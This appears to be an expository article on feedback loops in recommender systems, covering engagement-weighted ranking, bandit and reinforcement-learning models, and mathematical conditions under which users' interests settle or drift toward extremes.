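# Feedback loops and proxy objectives in recommender systems: when feeds drift toward extreme content

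## How a recommender learns from its users, and what drift means

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each user, such as posts on a social network, videos on a streaming service or products in a shop. Early recommenders helped people sort through the many articles, songs and videos they received over email lists, according to Dean, Dong and colleagues in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024). Large platforms now use recommender systems, and De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that recommended items make up the overwhelming majority of what people consume there.

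The platform also records engagement (clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares) and trains the next version of the recommender on this data. Today's recommendations therefore shape the data behind tomorrow's, which creates a feedback loop. The worry is that many small changes might add up, moving a feed or its reader far toward more partisan, more shocking or simply more monotonous material. People call this drift, but they use the word for several different things.

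### One recommendation, followed through the system

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its For You feed. When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline, puts the number of candidates at about 1,700. To find the strangers' posts, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old.

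Next comes prediction. For each surviving post a model estimates how likely the user is to react in each of several ways. X (2026), in the description that accompanies its May 2026 code, lists fifteen reactions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and blocking its author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

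Here p is the predicted probability of a reaction and w is its weight, which is negative for reactions such as blocking or reporting. The system shows the user the posts with the highest scores, with advertisements mixed in.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe estimating the probabilities as a forecasting task and setting the weights as a judgment the platform makes. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5; the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. In an invented example, a holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, 4% of a repost and 1% of a reply, while a provocative question has a 5% chance of a like, 1% of a repost and 2.5% of a reply. Under the 2023 weights, the question scores higher, 0.37 to 0.28. If only the reply weight changes, to 5.0, the photo scores higher, 0.19 to 0.16, even though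 the user and the posts are the same.

A policy is the full rule a recommender uses to choose what to show a user next, based on its data about that user. The weighted sum at its centre is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the platform optimises in place of what it, or the user, actually wants. A higher score can fail to reflect what either wants, since a furious reply adds as much to it as a delighted one. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users who filled in a questionnaire about their values. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

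Other platforms use the same design at different scales. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a Chinese short-video service whose system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores them with weights based on the company's business goals, and sends 10 to 20 at a time to the user's phone. A typical user sees about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. The system can log the user's response to every video, including those quickly swiped past.

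Retraining closes the feedback loop, and its frequency varies widely between systems. *DRanker* (2026) describes a system for the Disney+ homepage that samples viewing records daily and retrains several times a week. The live-stream advertising system in *TAGR* (2026), used at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, trains continually on incoming logs and periodically sends the updated model to the servers.

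However, the log is a skewed record of taste. People can respond only to items the system shows them (exposure bias), and they pay more attention to items at the top (position bias), as De Pasquale and colleagues note. An item may therefore have no clicks because nobody saw it. In *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations* (2026), Google engineers Bhadury and Rungta write that, as a consequence, models on short-video platforms memorise the patterns of already popular items, do worse on the long tail of less popular ones, and so reinforce the popularity they learned from.

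### The bandit view and the reinforcement learning view

Theorists describe this cycle in two main ways, which differ in what they take the user to be.

A bandit algorithm treats recommendation like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each option is an "arm", each response is a "reward", and the algorithm has to balance trying arms it has little data on (exploration) against repeating those that have brought high rewards. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment with real people, in which the arms were five comic series and the reward was the reader's enjoyment score from 1 to 9. One algorithm, epsilon-greedy, chose the series with the highest average score so far 90% of the time and otherwise picked at random among all five, so the current favourite came up 92% of the time. Another, upper confidence bound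 (UCB), adds a bonus to the average of any series it has seldom tried. A third, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible values for each series, draws one value from each range and picks the series with the highest draw.

All of these assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. Under this assumption, the tenth family comic should please the reader about as much as the first, whatever came in between. Leqi and colleagues tested this by giving readers the same number of comics from each series in two different orders. For one series, the average score differed by 0.57 points between the orders, in a session of under half an hour. Contextual bandits also use information about the user and the moment, but the usual theory still treats that information as independent of the algorithm's earlier choices.

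Reinforcement learning (RL) drops that restriction. It trains a policy to maximise total reward over many steps, where each action can change the situation for the next. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) set up a music feed this way in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*. The state is the listener's history, the action is the next track, and the reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track heard. Future rewards are multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. Suppose a familiar hit would bring a reward of 1.1 now and lead to two half-heard tracks at 0.05 each, while an unfamiliar song would bring only 0.1 but lead to two tracks at 1.1 each. A myopic system, which uses only the immediate response, plays the hit. Over three steps, the discounted total is about 1.19 for the hit and 1.98 for the unfamiliar song, so an RL policy with accurate predictions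 plays the song.

This model more realistically allows the listener to change, but its standard version assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the next response. It therefore can't account for a bad mood that leaves no trace in the listening history. A policy rewarded for later responses can also increase its reward by changing the listener.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much RL is in use. De Pasquale and colleagues call it largely experimental, while Leqi and colleagues point to earlier RL recommenders that ran on platforms as large as YouTube. Matveev and colleagues add that some deployed systems with an RL stage, such as OneRec, use it to match the platform's existing ranking model rather than to optimise long-term reward. Most working feeds are probably still closer to myopic prediction. Even a myopic system can change its user, though it gives that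 change no weight when choosing what to recommend.

### Four things that can move

Suppose someone's feed has far more true-crime videos in June than in January. The system may be showing more of them, the viewer may be choosing more of them, the viewer may have come to want them more, or creators may be making more. Any of these can happen without some of the others.

A sleep campaign on a Chinese short-video platform shows how hard it is to tell whether a recommender has found an existing taste or created a new one. For a week in spring 2022, the platform gave a random tenth of its users a small ranking boost, between one and five in the morning, for clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The boost ended for each user once one such clip had appeared. Late-night use in the boosted group rose by 14.75% that week, and overall use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and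 colleagues argue that the system had been showing too few celebrity videos to people who already liked them. In their account, the clips drew responses that the system would not otherwise have recorded, and it used those responses to choose later videos. If so, users' feeds and viewing changed but their tastes did not. This explanation fits the data, including a later shift of the feed toward related categories. But the rise in viewing would look much the same if the clips had created a new taste. Offering both groups the same set of videos some weeks later and comparing their choices would have been a cleaner test.

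Preference change means a lasting change in what a person would choose from the same fixed set of items. The comics experiment comes close to testing for this, because its readers saw the same series in the same amounts. But half an hour is too short to show that any change lasted, and boredom with a comic strip can wear off overnight.

Dean and colleagues formalize the distinction by treating the viewer and the recommender as two coupled systems. The viewer's state is a set of preferences, and the recommender's state is an estimate of them. Some simulations keep the preferences constant and still produce a feedback loop, because the estimate keeps changing as new clicks come in. A narrowing feed in such a simulation can therefore be evidence only of a change in the estimate, not in the viewer's preferences.

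People's choices are easier to observe than what they want, but data on those choices can give opposite impressions of a recommender's effect, depending on whether users are compared with each other or followed over time. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners who took a recommended item with a set probability and otherwise chose for themselves, while the recommender retrained at intervals. At the end of the runs, people who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied consumption. At any given level of reliance, though, each person's consumption became less varied over time.

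Creators are the part of the system that models most often leave out. They compete for places in the feed, and De Pasquale and colleagues describe them as moving toward formats that have drawn high engagement, such as emotionally charged or sensational ones. If true crime gets views, creators make more of it, and a viewer will see more of it even if neither their tastes nor the recommendation policy has changed.

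So evidence has to match the claim. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, compared the For You feed with the chronological Following feed on the same accounts and found more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts in For You. This is good evidence about what X shows, but not about whether anyone's views changed, or even whether the feed is changing over time, since a feed can have a constant tilt. The extra right-leaning content appeared for all types of user, which suggests a general property of the ranking more than a loop that amplifies each person's leanings.

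### What counts as extreme

In arguments about politics, "extreme" usually means far from the centre of a left–right scale. To measure it, a researcher gives each item or source a position, say from −1 to +1, and averages the distances from zero. Averaging the positions themselves would miss the extremity of a feed that is half far left and half far right, because its average position is zero even though its average distance is near one. Counting posts labelled only as left, right or neutral would also miss a feed's move from mildly left to far left. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's code can apply such labels, which the code comments describe as being for metrics only.

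Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, use a meaning with no politics in it. They give a user a number for interest in each category, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and measure how far the whole set has travelled from its starting point:

distance = √[ Σ (interest now − interest at the start)² ]

If interest in chess rises from 0.2 to 1.2, interest in cookery stays at 0.1 and interest in football falls from −0.1 to −0.6, the distance between the old and new interests is √(1 + 0 + 0.25), or about 1.12. An interest is extreme in this sense when the distance can grow without limit. This definition applies to chess as well as to conspiracy theories, and a person whose interests are strong from the start and don't change has a distance of zero.

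The last common meaning of drift is the share of harmful material in a feed, which depends on who defines harm. Li and Gao tested a scoring rule against two reasonable measures of misinformation and got different results. The rule held back posts with few expected replies and quotes. When they labelled posts by the credibility of the sites the posts linked to, the rule cut low-credibility sources' share of exposure by about 8% in simulation. But it did not demote posts whose individual claims a language model had rated misleading any more than it demoted other posts.

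### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

People often use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" as synonyms, but Jiang and colleagues distinguish them. They define an echo chamber as an effect in the user, whose interest in an item or category, or aversion to it, strengthens with repeated exposure. A filter bubble is an effect in the system, which selects only limited content to serve. Someone with fixed tastes who sees only chess videos is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber. If the system instead serves a random mixture, but the user's liking or dislike for each topic hardens with every exposure, the user is in an echo chamber without a filter bubble. Other authors use the terms more loosely. De Pasquale and colleagues, for instance, call an echo chamber an environment in which people meet only opinions like their own, which describes what people are exposed to. The narrower usage is worth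 keeping because the remedies differ. A more varied selection removes a filter bubble by definition, but it may only slow an echo chamber down.

The separation also suggests an order for examining a particular system. The first question is whether the user's taste responds to exposure and, if so, whether it settles or keeps changing. The second is how the learner exploits that response, whether by continuing to try other options, repeating whatever worked last, or planning for responses it can bring about later. The third is what the objective rewards, which can be checked by writing out the weights and seeing which posts score highly under them. The last is who else affects the ranking, since one person's recommendations also depend on other users' clicks and on what creators have learned to make.

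## Testing whether a user's interests settle or keep moving

Watching a cookery video might leave someone slightly keener on cookery, or slightly tired of it. One video has a tiny effect, so drift depends on whether many such effects cancel out or build on each other. A person's preferences are stable if their interests return to a resting point, or stay near one, while the recommender keeps showing them things. Theorists study this by writing down a rule that turns a person's current interest into their next one, then applying it repeatedly. Whether interests settle depends on the rule, so the main task is to find which part of the rule produces the result and whether real people behave that way.

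### A rule with one number to check

Jiang and colleagues begin with a user who sees the same item, or the same category, at every step. This removes the recommender's choices and leaves only the user's response. In their simplest version, the next interest is a straight-line function of the current one:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Here μ is the user's interest, k sets how strongly current interest affects the change, and b is a constant push. Interest has no natural unit, but the simulations convert it to a click probability with the S-shaped function σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of zero gives a probability of 50%.

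If k = 0.02 and b = 0, an interest that starts at 0.5 grows by 2% with each exposure and reaches about 3.6 after 100 exposures, while the click probability rises from 0.62 to 0.97. A user who starts at −0.5 moves just as far the other way, to a click probability of 0.03. With k = −0.02 and b = 0.01, an interest of 0.5 stays at 0.5 because the two terms cancel, and one that starts at 2 falls to about 0.7 after 100 exposures.

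In general the resting point is −b/k, and each exposure multiplies the distance from it by 1 + k. Interest therefore settles if k is between −2 and 0. If k is positive, any gap between the user and the resting point keeps growing. (Below −2, interest overshoots by more each time, which is hard to imagine in a person.)

The sign of k is very hard to detect in a short experiment. Starting from 0.5, the two rules give click probabilities of 0.625 and 0.622 after one exposure. By the usual statistical standards, telling them apart would take around 670,000 people in each group. After 100 exposures, two dozen per group would be enough.

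Most plausible rules are curved, since interest can't grow by 2% forever. The same check then works locally, with the slope of the curve at the resting point in place of 1 + k. If the absolute value of the slope is below 1 by some fixed margin everywhere, the rule is a contraction, so it has a single resting point and every user's interest settles there. Jiang and colleagues point out that this condition is almost impossible to verify, because nobody knows the true curve.

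A curved rule can also have several resting points. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, place opinions on a scale from −1 to 1 and give an item less influence the further it is from a person's current view. At one setting of their sensitivity parameter, repeatedly showing everyone an item at 0.4 brings them all to 0.4, and the contraction check guarantees that opinions also converge on the item's position for any item between zero and about 0.58. For items past 0.78, a second stable resting point appears. Solving their equation for an item at 0.9 gives stable points at 0.9 and about 0.05. A group whose members all start above roughly 0.55 adopts the item's position, while a group whose members all start below that ends up close to neutral.

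This result comes partly from how the model handles rejection. An item too far from a user's opinion to persuade them still moves that opinion toward zero, though it might be more natural for such an item to have no effect. Even so, the example shows why one user settling is poor evidence that another user with the same feed will settle in the same place.

### Two theorems about noisy interests

People's responses also vary unpredictably. Jiang and colleagues model this as μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + f(μₜ, ξₜ), where ξₜ is a new random draw at each step and f can be almost any function. Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that a user's interest, currently μ, falls or stays the same after an exposure.

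Theorem 1 assumes that F is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, and that there is some level m for which

F(μ, 0) < 1 whenever μ ≥ m, and F(μ, 0) > 0 whenever μ ≤ m.

Then, with probability 1, lim sup |μₜ| = ∞. Suppose that a user above some level always has a chance of becoming more interested, and a user below it always has a chance of becoming less interested. Their interest will then eventually pass any limit. Jiang and colleagues call this weak degeneracy. They prove it by showing that, within any bounded range, there is always at least some minimum chance of a run of steps long enough to leave the range. Because the user gets endlessly many tries, such a run eventually happens.

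The theorem places no condition on what happens after interest reaches an extreme level. Adding bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the earlier settling rule (k = −0.02, b = 0.01) makes steps up and down possible at every level, so the theorem applies. Yet interest keeps returning to 0.5 and spends about 95% of its time between −0.5 and 1.5. It will eventually pass 5, but the chance of finding it there at any given step is less than one in a billion billion. If the noise can never exceed 0.1 in either direction, an interest that starts at 0.5 always stays between −4.5 and 5.5, and the theorem no longer applies. Weak degeneracy is therefore a poor test for drift, because it can depend on the extreme tail of the noise, which cannot be measured from a viewing log.

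Theorem 2 is much more useful. It keeps the conditions of Theorem 1, assumes that no single step is larger than some constant c, and adds a condition on the average step f̄(μ). For some ε > 0,

f̄(μ) > ε for all sufficiently large μ, and f̄(μ) < −ε for all sufficiently negative μ.

Then μₜ → ∞ or μₜ → −∞ with probability 1, which Jiang and colleagues call strong degeneracy. The condition requires a very keen user to become keener on average by at least a fixed amount each time, and a very averse user to become more averse in the same way. The noisy settling rule fails this condition because its average step at high interest is downward. Infinite interest is an idealisation of a user whose click probability approaches 0 or 1 and stays there.

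Jiang and colleagues then apply Theorem 2 to the model behind their simulations, and here they claim too much. In that model the user clicks with probability σ(μ). Interest rises by δ after a click and falls by δ otherwise, and each item has its own δ, which they draw evenly from the range −0.01 to 0.01. They write that interest goes to plus or minus infinity for every item. But the average step is

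δσ(μ) − δ(1 − σ(μ)) = δ(2σ(μ) − 1)

The bracket is positive for a keen user and negative for an averse one. If δ is positive, the step moves both users' interest further from zero, and Theorem 2 applies. If δ is negative, a click makes the user less interested, and both users' interest moves back toward zero. With δ = −0.01, interest ends up within 0.2 of zero nearly all the time, which corresponds to a click probability between 45% and 55%.

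Interest runs away for about half the items and settles for the rest. Both halves satisfy Theorem 1, so weak degeneracy does not show whether interest will settle. The correction also matters for Jiang and colleagues' comparison of bandit algorithms under this model, because an algorithm can favour one half of the items over the other. Where interest runs away, it does so fairly slowly. Even with the largest δ, it takes about 490 exposures to go from 0.5 to 3.6, compared with 100 under the linear rule.

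### A preference vector that always grows

These models treat each item separately, so watching one chess video doesn't affect the user's interest in another. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a user of a more realistic recommender, which describes every item by a list of features x and the user by a list of weights u. The score s = u·x is high when the item's features match the user's weights, and σ(s) is the predicted probability that the user will like the item. The system picks items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked. After each response, it adjusts u a little to bring its predictions closer to what the user did.

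The user, meanwhile, has a tendency to strengthen existing leanings. Kalimeris and colleagues describe it with a drift function:

r(s) = K·s·e^(−s²), with K ≈ 2.33

This is zero for an item with a score of zero, peaks at a score of about 0.7, and fades for items on which the user already has a firm opinion. The true probability that the user likes the item is then

π(x) = σ(s) + γ·α·r(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is. The factor α is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.7, the system predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the true chance is 83%. With a score of −0.7, it predicts 33% and the true chance is 17%.

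A fixed point is a set of weights at which the system has, on average, no reason to adjust. If the items' features vary in enough directions, the only fixed point is u = 0, where the system expects a 50% chance of a like for everything. From any other start, u gets longer at every step. Substituting the user's response into the average update gives

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + Σ cₓ(uₜ·x)x, with every cₓ > 0

Taking the dot product of both sides with uₜ gives |uₜ|² + Σ cₓ(uₜ·x)² on the right, which is larger than |uₜ|². The new vector therefore extends further in the direction of uₜ than uₜ does, so it is longer. A longer weight vector generally means scores further from zero. Kalimeris and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated, every nonzero score grows in magnitude and keeps its sign.

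I think most of this result is built into the assumptions, because the model has no independent record of what the user likes. It defines the user's taste as the system's current prediction plus a gap in the same direction. When the system raises its prediction to close the gap, the user's taste rises too and a new gap opens. In effect, Kalimeris and colleagues assume that the system always underestimates how strongly people feel, and they deduce that its estimates keep getting stronger. If the user had fixed tastes that the system could represent, the same learning procedure could find them and stop.

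Steady growth can also be very slow. In a one-item version of the model with γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the score takes roughly 50 updates to go from 0.5 to 2 and nearly 8,000 to reach 3. If the learning rate shrinks quickly enough, the weights can keep growing forever without passing a ceiling, as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … does. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the rate of growth an open question.

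The researchers also ran simulations that started from real film and song ratings. Over 750 rounds, the predicted chance of a like moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for the others. However, the simulated users responded according to the same formula, so the results don't show whether real people follow it. The researchers' Facebook experiment tested a remedy rather than this assumption. A platform could check the assumption by showing people some randomly chosen items and comparing its predictions with their responses. If a gap between the two reopened after every retraining, that would support the drift function.

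### Liking what agrees and resisting what doesn't

Kalimeris and colleagues tie the user's taste to the system's prediction, but a user can also reinforce their own tastes with no help from a prediction. Psychologists use the term biased assimilation for the tendency to accept evidence that agrees with one's views and pick holes in evidence that doesn't. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, turn this into a rule about directions. A person's views are an arrow p of length 1, an item is another such arrow q, and their dot product p·q, from −1 to 1, measures how much the person agrees with the item. After seeing it, the person's views become

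p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

where η > 0 sets how strongly the item influences them. If the person agrees with the item, their arrow turns toward it. If they disagree, it turns away.

Hązła and colleagues used the rule to study messages that everyone receives, such as advertising campaigns. They proved that if opinions start evenly spread and everyone hears the same random messages, the population splits into two equal camps with opposite views, even without personalisation. In *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021) say the proofs of strong polarization cover specialised cases. *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (2025) studies the related case of people who influence each other.

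Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, apply the same rule to a recommender that picks items for one person. They start with the case where it repeats a single item. Each exposure multiplies the part of p that lies along q by 1 + η and leaves the rest unchanged, so after rescaling, the arrow points more nearly along q. With η = 0.1, a user whose affinity for the item starts at 0.5 reaches 0.97 after 20 exposures, and one who starts at −0.5 reaches −0.97.

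This makes a recommender's job almost trivial. Suppose a perfect recommendation earns an affinity of 1 each time. A system that repeats any item the user mildly likes loses only a fixed total compared with perfection, however long it runs, and in the example that total is at most about 17. The system doesn't need to learn much about the user, because the user's taste comes to match whatever it shows. If a platform has only a few items, many different people end up with the same few tastes, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

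They then consider a different goal, keeping the user's taste close to where it began. Repeating the best-matching item fails unless it matches perfectly, because even a small mismatch pulls the user toward the item. A random mixture of items can do better. Suppose the user's taste points north, and the platform has one item 30° to the west of north and another 30° to the east. If it shows each with equal probability, each exposure strengthens the northward part of the user's taste by 0.75η on average and any sideways part by 0.25η. The northward part grows faster, so the user's taste stays roughly where it was.

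If the two items are 60° from north, the numbers swap and the sideways pull is now stronger. The user ends up liking one item and disliking the other, even though the platform shows both equally often. In general, for the starting taste to be stable, it must be the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ, which is the direction that the mixture strengthens most. A balanced feed can therefore push someone to one side if its items are too far from their taste.

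The guarantee assumes that people become less impressionable with each recommendation, because if η is constant, the latest item always shifts the user's taste off course. It also requires the platform to know the user's initial taste, which it can only learn by showing items that change that taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that responses to a sufficiently varied set of items can determine the initial taste locally if there is no noise, but they leave a practical method to future work. The proof is also loose. With its constant at the stated upper limit of 175, it guarantees nothing for the 30° pair until the user has seen billions of items, though their 100 simulated runs illustrate convergence.

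A more basic doubt about the rule is that an item and its exact opposite have the same effect, and nobody can ever be argued out of a position directly. Hązła and colleagues acknowledge that some research finds exposure to conflicting views reduces polarization, although they also cite a social media experiment in which it increased polarization. The rule also has no pull back to a baseline, so even a very small η eventually has a large effect.

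Biased assimilation doesn't always lead to extreme opinions. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, study a person whose opinion is a number from 0 to 1 and whose surroundings never change. A parameter b measures how much extra weight the person gives to information that agrees with them, where b = 0 means no extra weight. They prove that the person settles at an intermediate opinion if b is below 1 and goes to one extreme or the other if b is above 1.

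Suppose 60% of what the person hears supports the view at 1. With no bias, they settle at 0.6. With a bias of strength b = 0.5, they settle at about 0.69, which is more extreme than their surroundings but stable. With b = 2, a person who starts above 0.4 moves to 1, while one who starts below 0.4 moves to 0. So experiments showing that people assimilate information in a biased way are not enough to predict whether their views will move to 0 or 1. We also need to know how strong the bias is.

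### Boredom, recovery and familiarity

All the runaway results rest on the assumption that liking something makes a person like it more, but often the opposite happens. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models enjoyment that falls with each consecutive exposure to an item and recovers toward its original level when the item is absent.

Suppose a user's enjoyment of an item starts at 2 and drops by 0.3 for each unit of boredom. Each viewing adds one unit of boredom, and a fifth of the existing boredom wears off at each step. If the user sees the item at every step, boredom levels off at 5 units and enjoyment at 0.5. After ten steps without the item, enjoyment is back to about 1.8. Boredom follows the linear rule with 1 + k = 0.8, so it passes the stability check.

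Some kinds of drift are still possible when viewers get bored. A viewer who tires of mild clips may find stronger ones more appealing by comparison, and a model that treats each category separately can't represent this effect.

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that models of changing taste should start from effects that psychologists have measured. One of these is hedonic adaptation, in which satisfaction returns to a baseline. In the experiments they collect, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. Happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings, and students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days.

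Mere exposure has the opposite effect, since people tend to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, viewers rated the proportions of invented products about 0.2 points higher on a 7-point scale for each extra time they saw them. The increase was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. At 0.2 points per exposure, 30 exposures would take a rating from the bottom of the scale to the top, so the effect must eventually level off.

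Curmei and colleagues model mere exposure as a move of a fixed fraction γ of the way toward whatever the person has just seen:

next preference = preference + γ(item − preference)

For a constant feed, this is the linear rule with k = −γ, so the person's taste settles at the content of the feed. Someone whose feed is 90% horror will drift a long way toward horror and then stop. This is stable in the mathematical sense, but it may still be exactly what people worry about. Under hedonic adaptation, by contrast, the resting point is a property of the person, and the feed can't move it.

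Curmei and colleagues also criticise models in which people end up consuming one type of content almost all the time, because real people are unlikely to behave this way. This seems a reasonable check on a model's long-run predictions, but it doesn't show that smaller or slower changes are harmless. They don't claim that their own models would fit data from a real platform.

### What the comics experiment found

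Few experiments measure how people's enjoyment changes while they follow a sequence of recommendations. The comics experiment by Leqi and colleagues is one, and its details matter for what we can conclude from it. The two reading orders it compared used the same 50 comics, ten from each series. One order rotated through the series, and the other showed all ten comics from a series before moving to the next. The researchers analysed 316 people who passed their attention checks, of whom 40 read the rotating order and 38 the repeating one. (The others chose for themselves or had an algorithm choose.)

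The table gives the average score under the rotating order minus the average under the repeating order, on the experiment's 9-point scale. Heavy readers are people who read comics daily.

| Series | All readers | Heavy readers | Light readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Political, conservative | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
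| Political, liberal | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

Across all readers, the differences for the family series and both political series were statistically significant at the 10% level the researchers chose. Boredom with repetition would explain the positive numbers. For light readers, the gap between the two orders also widened as the session went on. Heavy readers seem to have preferred repetition, which might mean they tire more slowly or enjoy getting into a series.

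These results call for caution, partly because the repeating order puts each series in one part of the session, so any general fatigue would also lower the scores of a series near the end. The subgroups are small, with 17 heavy readers in one order and 16 in the other. All five differences are negative for heavy readers and positive for light ones, but we would also see this if a few unusually generous scorers had landed in one group by chance. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat one reader's scores for different comics as independent.

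The experiment is decent evidence that enjoyment depends on what came before. It is much weaker evidence about the form of that dependence, and ten comics per series are too few to show whether enjoyment would level off. The results also suggest that asking people afterwards how their tastes have changed is a poor substitute for measuring those tastes repeatedly. Readers recognised comics they had seen at least 90% of the time, but they remembered whether they had rated one highly only 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the group.

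### Conditions for stability and how to check them

Together, these models suggest what a platform would need to find before it could call its users' preferences stable.

- Strong interests weaken under further exposure. To see this, show a category at a fixed rate to randomly chosen users with different levels of interest, including very keen ones, and compare how they change. Interest needs measuring twice at the start, once to sort people into groups and once as the baseline. Otherwise people who scored high by luck will appear to have lost interest.
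- The effects of exposure wear off. Withhold a category from a random group for several weeks, then let them and a comparison group choose from the same set of items.
- People with the same feed end up in the same place. This requires users who start far apart and see the same material for a long time. If they form two clusters, there may be two resting points.
- The resting point doesn't follow the feed. Give random groups different mixtures of content and later offer them an identical menu. If their choices still match the mixtures they saw, their tastes are only as stable as the feed is.
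- Disliked items don't drive people further away. A small random share of items that the system expects a user to dislike would show whether their aversion grows, as the rule used by Hązła and colleagues implies, or fades with familiarity.
- The system's predictions catch up with the user. Compare predicted and actual responses to randomly chosen items before and after each retraining. If people keep liking high-scoring items more than predicted, and low-scoring items less, their tastes may be moving ahead of the system in the way Kalimeris and colleagues assume.

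## What bandit algorithms do when interests respond to exposure

If a user's interest in an item grows each time they see it, the system affects that interest by choosing how often to show the item. A bandit algorithm bases this choice on a running record of clicks, usually on the assumption that showing an item doesn't change its appeal.

### How three algorithms pick the next item

Suppose a system has shown one item 100 times and received 60 clicks, and has shown another 10 times and received 5. A greedy algorithm compares the click rates, 0.6 and 0.5, and picks the first item.

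In the version of UCB that Jiang and colleagues tested, an item's score after t steps and n showings is

score = click rate + √(2 log(1 + t log² t) / n)

The second term, the bonus, is about 0.39 for the first item and 1.24 for the second, so UCB picks the second. Thompson sampling represents each item's plausible click rates with a beta distribution whose parameters are 1 + clicks and 1 + non-clicks. The second item gets the higher draw about a quarter of the time.

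Each showing makes these records more accurate if the user's interests are fixed, but if interests respond to exposure, it also changes the interest that the record is supposed to measure. Suppose the first item got 20 clicks in its first 50 showings and 40 in its next 50. Its recorded click rate is 0.6, the same as if it had got 30 clicks in each 50. All three algorithms become more likely to pick an item as its click rate rises, and the extra showings may raise the rate further.

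### Five algorithms and one simulated user

Jiang and colleagues simulated this with a pool of 100 items, setting the user's initial interest in each between −1 and 1. At each step the system shows five items, and the user responds according to the click rule from the stability analysis. Under that rule, interest drifts without limit for items with a positive δ and settles near zero for the rest.

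The researchers ran five algorithms for 5,000 steps, averaged the results over 30 runs, and measured how far the user's whole set of interests had moved from its starting point. The table lists the algorithms from fastest to slowest drift.

| Algorithm | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the highest δ |
| Oracle | Those with the highest true interest at that moment |
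| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest random draws |
| UCB | Those with the highest click rate plus bonus |
| Random | Any five |

Under every algorithm except random, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. Most of the difference in speed comes from this concentration. In 5,000 steps the system fills 25,000 slots. That is 250 showings per item if it spreads them evenly, or 5,000 per item if it always shows the same five. With δ = 0.01, an interest that starts at 0.5 reaches about 1.6 after 250 showings and about 49 after 5,000.

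The distance measure also exaggerates the gap because it squares the changes before adding them. Moving five interests by 10 units each gives a distance of 22, while moving 100 interests by half a unit each gives a distance of 5, although the total movement is the same. Under the random algorithm, the user's interests drift slowly by this measure, but far more of them change.

Jiang and colleagues also write that the optimal oracle maximises long-term engagement, which can't be right in this model. About half of the items with the highest δ start with negative interest. Showing the user those items makes the user dislike them more, until they get almost no clicks. The published plots show some interests continuing to rise and others continuing to fall under this algorithm.

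### Accuracy, exploration and new items

The ordinary oracle ranks items without information about δ, but it ends up favouring those that reinforce themselves. If the top item has a negative δ, interest sinks until another item overtakes it. If δ is positive, interest usually climbs and the item keeps its place. Thompson sampling and UCB filter items in the same way, but they work from noisy click rates and give more showings to items that turn out badly, so a more accurate model can speed up drift.

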